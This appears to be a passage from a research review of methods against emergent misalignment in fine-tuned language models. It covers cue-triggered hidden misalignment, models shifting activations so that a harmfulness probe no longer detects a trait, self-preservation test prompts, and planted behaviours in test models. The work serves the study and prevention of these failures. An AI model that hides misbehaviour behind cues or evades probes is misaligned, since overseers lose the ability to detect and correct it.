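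Emergent misalignment does not fit this rule neatly. Marks lists it among the problems suited to interpretability, but only if the trainer is not allowed to change the data, and developers usually are. Eight known questions expose the fault, a language model can score the answers, and harmless examples are easy to get. Ordinary training should therefore do well once the effect is known, as it did when Kaczér and colleagues added 5% harmless data. The case for interpretability is stronger before anyone has thought to test a coding model on unrelated topics such as marriage.

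### What each method needs

In this table, "by inspection" means a person or a language model reads features or directions and picks out the unwanted ones. The last column shows whether the method needs a model that someone has already seen misbehave.

| Method | Unwanted concept named in advance | Trained SAE | Labelled counterexamples | Model known to misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | No, by inspection | Yes | No | No |
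| Concept ablation fine-tuning | No, by inspection | For one version | No | No |
| CAST | No, by inspection | Yes | No | No |
| GRASP | No | No | No | No |
| Preventative steering | Yes | No | No | No |
| BLOCK-EM | No | Yes | Test prompts and a judge | Yes |
| Reward shaping | Yes | Optional | Examples of the concept | No |
| Linear concept erasure | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Group-robust training | Yes | No | Yes | No |
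| Inoculation prompting | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selected harmless data | No | No | No | Yes, from other datasets |
| Early stopping | No | No | Test prompts and a judge | No |

SHIFT, concept ablation fine-tuning, CAST and GRASP meet Marks's condition, at least in principle. SHIFT and GRASP begin with an ordinary training run, but they don't require anyone to have seen the resulting model fail. In most of the experiments, though, the researchers knew the fault before they started, as with gender in SHIFT. CAST came closer to a real search, because nobody knew in advance which formatting features would matter.

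BLOCK-EM does not meet the condition, because its search needs test prompts and a judge, which amount to disambiguating data. A trainer who has both could generate good answers to similar prompts and add those answers to the fine-tuning set.

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting both require only the name of a trait, so steering has to work better than prompting to justify needing access to the model's activations. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, steering did work better on subtly harmful advice, but the model performed somewhat worse on the narrow task.

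### Methods that use labelled counterexamples

*Group-robust training* looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L of whichever group g is worst off:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

Suppose a training set has 475 male professors, 475 female nurses, 25 female professors and 25 male nurses. A classifier that uses only gender is 95% accurate overall but gets everyone in the two small groups wrong. The worst-group loss comes from those two groups, so training has to shift weight from gender to profession. The method requires gender and profession labels for each person, and some people in every group. The ambiguous set has no female professors or male nurses, so the worst-group loss covers only male professors and female nurses. Classifying by gender and classifying by profession both fit these groups perfectly.

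Linear concept erasure has the same limitation. LEACE makes the average activation the same for every value of a concept, with the smallest possible change, so that no linear classifier can predict the concept. In the earlier toy activations, the average for women minus the average for men is (3, 0, 0) on balanced data, and removing that difference leaves the information about nursing unchanged. If every woman is a nurse and every man a professor, the difference becomes something like (3, 2, 0). Removing it also makes the averages for nurses and professors equal, so no linear classifier can tell the professions apart.

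Where the labels exist, as in the CLIP experiments and the SCR benchmark, interpretability methods should be compared with group-robust training and LEACE. The case for SHIFT's usefulness depends on such labels being unavailable.

### The best performers have not met

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and a KL penalty, and judged their own the best. Kaczér and colleagues compared their own method with the same three and also judged theirs the best. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test selected safety data, Kaczér and colleagues did not test BLOCK-EM, and neither group tested concept ablation fine-tuning, so each conclusion holds only for the methods that group compared.

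BLOCK-EM's 93% reduction in misalignment and the 94.3% reduction from the best data selection are not directly comparable, because they come from different models, judges, prompts and datasets. The initial misalignment rates also differed. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice made 40% of the Llama model's answers misaligned, while the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ranged from 4% to 26%.

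The two winning methods also can't be compared by how much each outperformed the methods both were tested against, because those methods' results can depend on the model. Inoculation prompting, for example, did much better in one of Kaczér and colleagues' models than in the other.

A direct test would take fairly little extra work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their features for Llama-3.1-8B, and the misaligned models that BLOCK-EM's search requires could also score candidate safety examples. The test should vary the strength of every method and repeat each run, since Kaczér and colleagues' main scores come from single runs.

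### Early stopping

Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping on a much wider range of models than has been used to test the other remedies. They fine-tuned twelve open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code as a control. They used two random seeds for nearly all the configurations. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in about 40 steps, with roughly eight saved checkpoints.

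In the misalignment test, the models completed 240 sentences three times each. One sentence began "When my existence is threatened, I would". Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. A checkpoint counted as safe if the model trained on insecure code did not differ significantly from its control.

They measured task learning by how far a code-security score had fallen relative to its total fall over the run. If the score starts at 90, ends at 20 and stands at 25 at the last safe checkpoint, the model has learned 65/70 of the task, or 93%. These are the seven runs that became misaligned:

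| Task learned by the last safe step | Last safe step | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 75.1% | 12 | Qwen3-235B, second run |
| 87.2% | 28 | Llama-3.1-70B |
| 93.3% | 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), first run |
| 96.6% | 24 | Qwen3-235B, first run |
| 98.5% | 36 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) |
| 100% | 8 | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B), second run |
| 100% | 32 | Qwen3-30B-Base |

In five of the seven runs, training could have stopped with at least 90% of the task learned and no significant misalignment. This is more encouraging than Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which a 32-billion-parameter model was still improving at the task when misalignment began.

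A checkpoint can count as safe even when it is noticeably worse than its control. One finished run of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points below its control but counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.051. A run of Qwen3-235B scored 1.02 points below its control and counted as misaligned, with a p-value under 0.001. The different labels reflect measurement noise more than a difference between the models. A developer would do better to decide how large a drop is acceptable and collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

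The right stopping point also depends on the test. Schreiber and Goldstein ran TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on the same checkpoints. The DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run that looked safe up to step 36 on the sentence completions was last safe on TruthfulQA at step 3, when the model had learned 5.9% of the task. Relying on the completions alone would have meant keeping an untruthful model. Of the 13 runs that became less truthful, 11 could have been stopped in time, with 99% of the task learned on average.

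Early stopping did much worse on reckless medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared on the sentence completions after the models had learned 38.6% of the task, and none of the twelve models could keep 90% of the task by stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between bad medical advice and the test's questions about safety and harm.

This limits early stopping as an alternative to the interpretability methods, which have mostly been tested on small models. Those models barely become misaligned after training on insecure code, but they do after training on bad advice. With bad advice, stopping early would probably reduce performance on the narrow task far more than BLOCK-EM or added data did. For very large models trained on insecure code, early stopping looks like the best remedy so far, and it doesn't require interpreting any features.

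It does require checkpoints, which OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide. Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o with the learning rate at 3% of its default. The gap between the insecure and secure models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better setting may exist.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

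A model that passes evaluation at its early-stopping point may still be misaligned when given adversarial prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that, under such prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code control, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained model.

*Conditional misalignment* looks for this problem in three common remedies: mixing harmless data into the fine-tuning set, training on harmless data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three greatly reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but some of it returned when the prompt resembled the fine-tuning data. The harmful answers were again about subjects far from the training task.

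In the main mixing experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. They then asked the models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, both plainly and with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. When 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the plain questions but to 25.0% of those with the coding prompt. Cutting the insecure code to 20% lowered the rate with the coding prompt only to 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates with the coding prompt were 43.3% at 90% insecure code and 31.2% at 20%.

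The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

A toy model shows how mixing in harmless examples can hide misbehaviour. Let a model's tendency to misbehave be b + ck, where k is 1 if the prompt contains a cue such as code and 0 otherwise. Every harmful example contains the cue and pushes b + c towards 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both equally, to b = c = 0.5, so the model misbehaves at strength 0.5 without the cue and 1 with it. Harmless examples without the cue push b towards 0. The model can fit both kinds of data with b = 0 and c = 1, so that it no longer misbehaves without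 the cue but still misbehaves at strength 1 with it. Real remedies do better, since they also lowered the rate of misbehaviour when the cue was present.

Training on harmless data afterwards reduced misalignment more than mixing it in. After further training on 10,000 helpful answers, a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That is still about ten times the rate without that prompt, but far below the 22.3% from mixing.

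For inoculation, the strongest cue was often the training prompt itself. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. With that prompt restored, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. Adding written reasoning to the same training answers lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. These details matter because Anthropic uses inoculation in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and reasons before giving them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which tries to remove this trigger with further training, tests every model both without a system prompt and with the inoculation prompt restored. Any comparison that includes inoculation should test both conditions too.

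The finding weakens the strongest non-interpretability baseline. As *Conditional misalignment* points out, Kaczér and colleagues' selected safety data are a form of mixing, so their low scores on general questions may hide misalignment that a cue would bring out. This does not show that the interpretability methods are better, because *Conditional misalignment* did not test preventative steering or a KL penalty, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu evaluated BLOCK-EM on general prompts without cues from the fine-tuning data.

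There is some reason to expect BLOCK-EM to do well on such a test, because its penalty applies to the harmful examples themselves, where the cue is present, whereas harmless chat data train the model's behavior on other prompts. Under that penalty, the model cannot simply activate the malicious features only on prompts about code. It could still use other directions in that context, as it evidently did when misalignment returned after a second pass through the data.

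### Removing a trait or hiding it from a probe

When a penalty on an internal signal falls to zero, the model may have lost the trait, or it may still have the trait in a form the signal doesn't detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares these two outcomes directly in models trained to avoid activations that a probe classed as harmful or dishonest. The training included no examples of good answers to the requests that produced those activations. In the simplest version, the probe gives each token's activation h a score z = w·h + b, which is positive for harmful text. The token's loss is max(0, 1 + z), and a KL penalty on ordinary instructions keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

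If a token scores z = 2, its loss is 3. Moving the activation along −w until z = −1 brings the loss to zero. The model can do this without changing its answer if later layers do not depend on that direction, or if they adjust to the shift.

This is roughly what happened with fixed probes. The researchers started with a Llama 3 8B model whose refusals had been removed and a Mistral 7B model that had never learned to refuse. The probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability changed little.

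Updated probes also made Qwen3-14B more honest. Its score on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16.

Training against updated probes changed the models' behaviour without removing the concepts of harmfulness and honesty. When the researchers fitted new linear probes from scratch after this training, the probes separated harmful from harmless text about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 compared with 0.88–0.89 in the original models. For honesty, the AUROC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99.

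That result is reassuring about monitoring because it shows that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless writing. But the new probes learned from existing texts with known labels, so the result does not show that a probe would detect a harmful aim of the model's own if the model concealed it.

The training also didn't teach the models what to do instead. At the selected checkpoints, at most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, one model described a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. After the honesty training, however, the model's answers remained coherent and on topic.

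Harmful compliance is easy to elicit and detect, so Marks's rule predicts that ordinary training should work better here. On Mistral, probe training balanced safety and ability better than DPO when both had little data, but the two were comparable at 5,000 pairs of answers. Probe training's advantage was therefore that it needed fewer examples, which matters if examples are expensive.

Updated probes may be less effective against emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards harmful answers, which the training objective in this experiment did not, so it keeps pushing the model toward representations that the probe misses. This happened in Fel and colleagues' small network, where the unwanted feature helped with the task. The closest test on language models is BLOCK-EM's second search, which helped, but perhaps only because it led to a penalty on more features.

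### Test models that researchers train on purpose

Nearly all the evidence on finding unwanted behaviour comes from models that researchers trained to have it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the method used to plant a behaviour affects how easily interpretability tools can find it. They trained 61 small models to believe false facts about baking cakes, to favour Italian food or to bring up submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they adjusted the training so that models made by different methods showed it about equally often.

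The tools still performed very differently. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, revealed the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. For models that had learned the behaviour from another trained model's answers, the figure was 16.3%. The researchers also built the behaviour into the model's normal preference training, which they consider more realistic than adding it afterwards. The oracle then succeeded only 10.8% of the time. SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

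These models have about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, but the results suggest that the usual test models make interpretability look better than it is. Most experiments on emergent misalignment use models made by narrowly fine-tuning a finished model, the kind of training that tended to leave more readable traces. BLOCK-EM also compares the misaligned model with an untouched original, and Szablewski and colleagues' tools generally did best with such a comparison. A developer whose harmful examples were scattered through a long training process might have no clean original to compare against.

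A test can also credit interpretability for something a simple question would have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, controlled for this with 720 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, for instance about buying a car, according to a hidden decision tree that used one to four of ten listed properties. Some models learned to explain their rule faithfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest learned no explanation. A language-model agent saw ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows its accuracy in percent:

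| Information or method | No explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Ten decisions, searched by a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

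When the model explained itself faithfully, asking it worked at least as well as any internal tool. When its explanations were false, relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each input property contributes to the answer, added about four to five points. This fits Marks's rule, though the gain is small. In those cases, a program that used no internal information, but was built on the knowledge that the model's rule was a decision tree, did almost as well as relevance patching.

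In *Pando*, descriptions of SAE features added nothing to the ten decisions. This result is more troubling for methods like SHIFT, which also rank features by their estimated effect on the output and then read their descriptions. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching distinguished the properties a model used from those it ignored, while the SAE scores did so no better than chance.

*Pando*'s setting may be unusually hard for SAEs, although Zhong and colleagues consider it easy and therefore take the failures as a warning about real audits. The SAEs were built for the original Gemma models, before fine-tuning added an arbitrary rule about attributes such as a car's colour and horsepower. Such a rule is unlikely to have its own SAE feature, whereas Wang and colleagues found a feature for a malicious persona in GPT-4o. *Pando* may therefore understate how useful SAEs are for emergent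 misalignment, although narrow fine-tuning makes that misalignment easier to find than it would be in practice.
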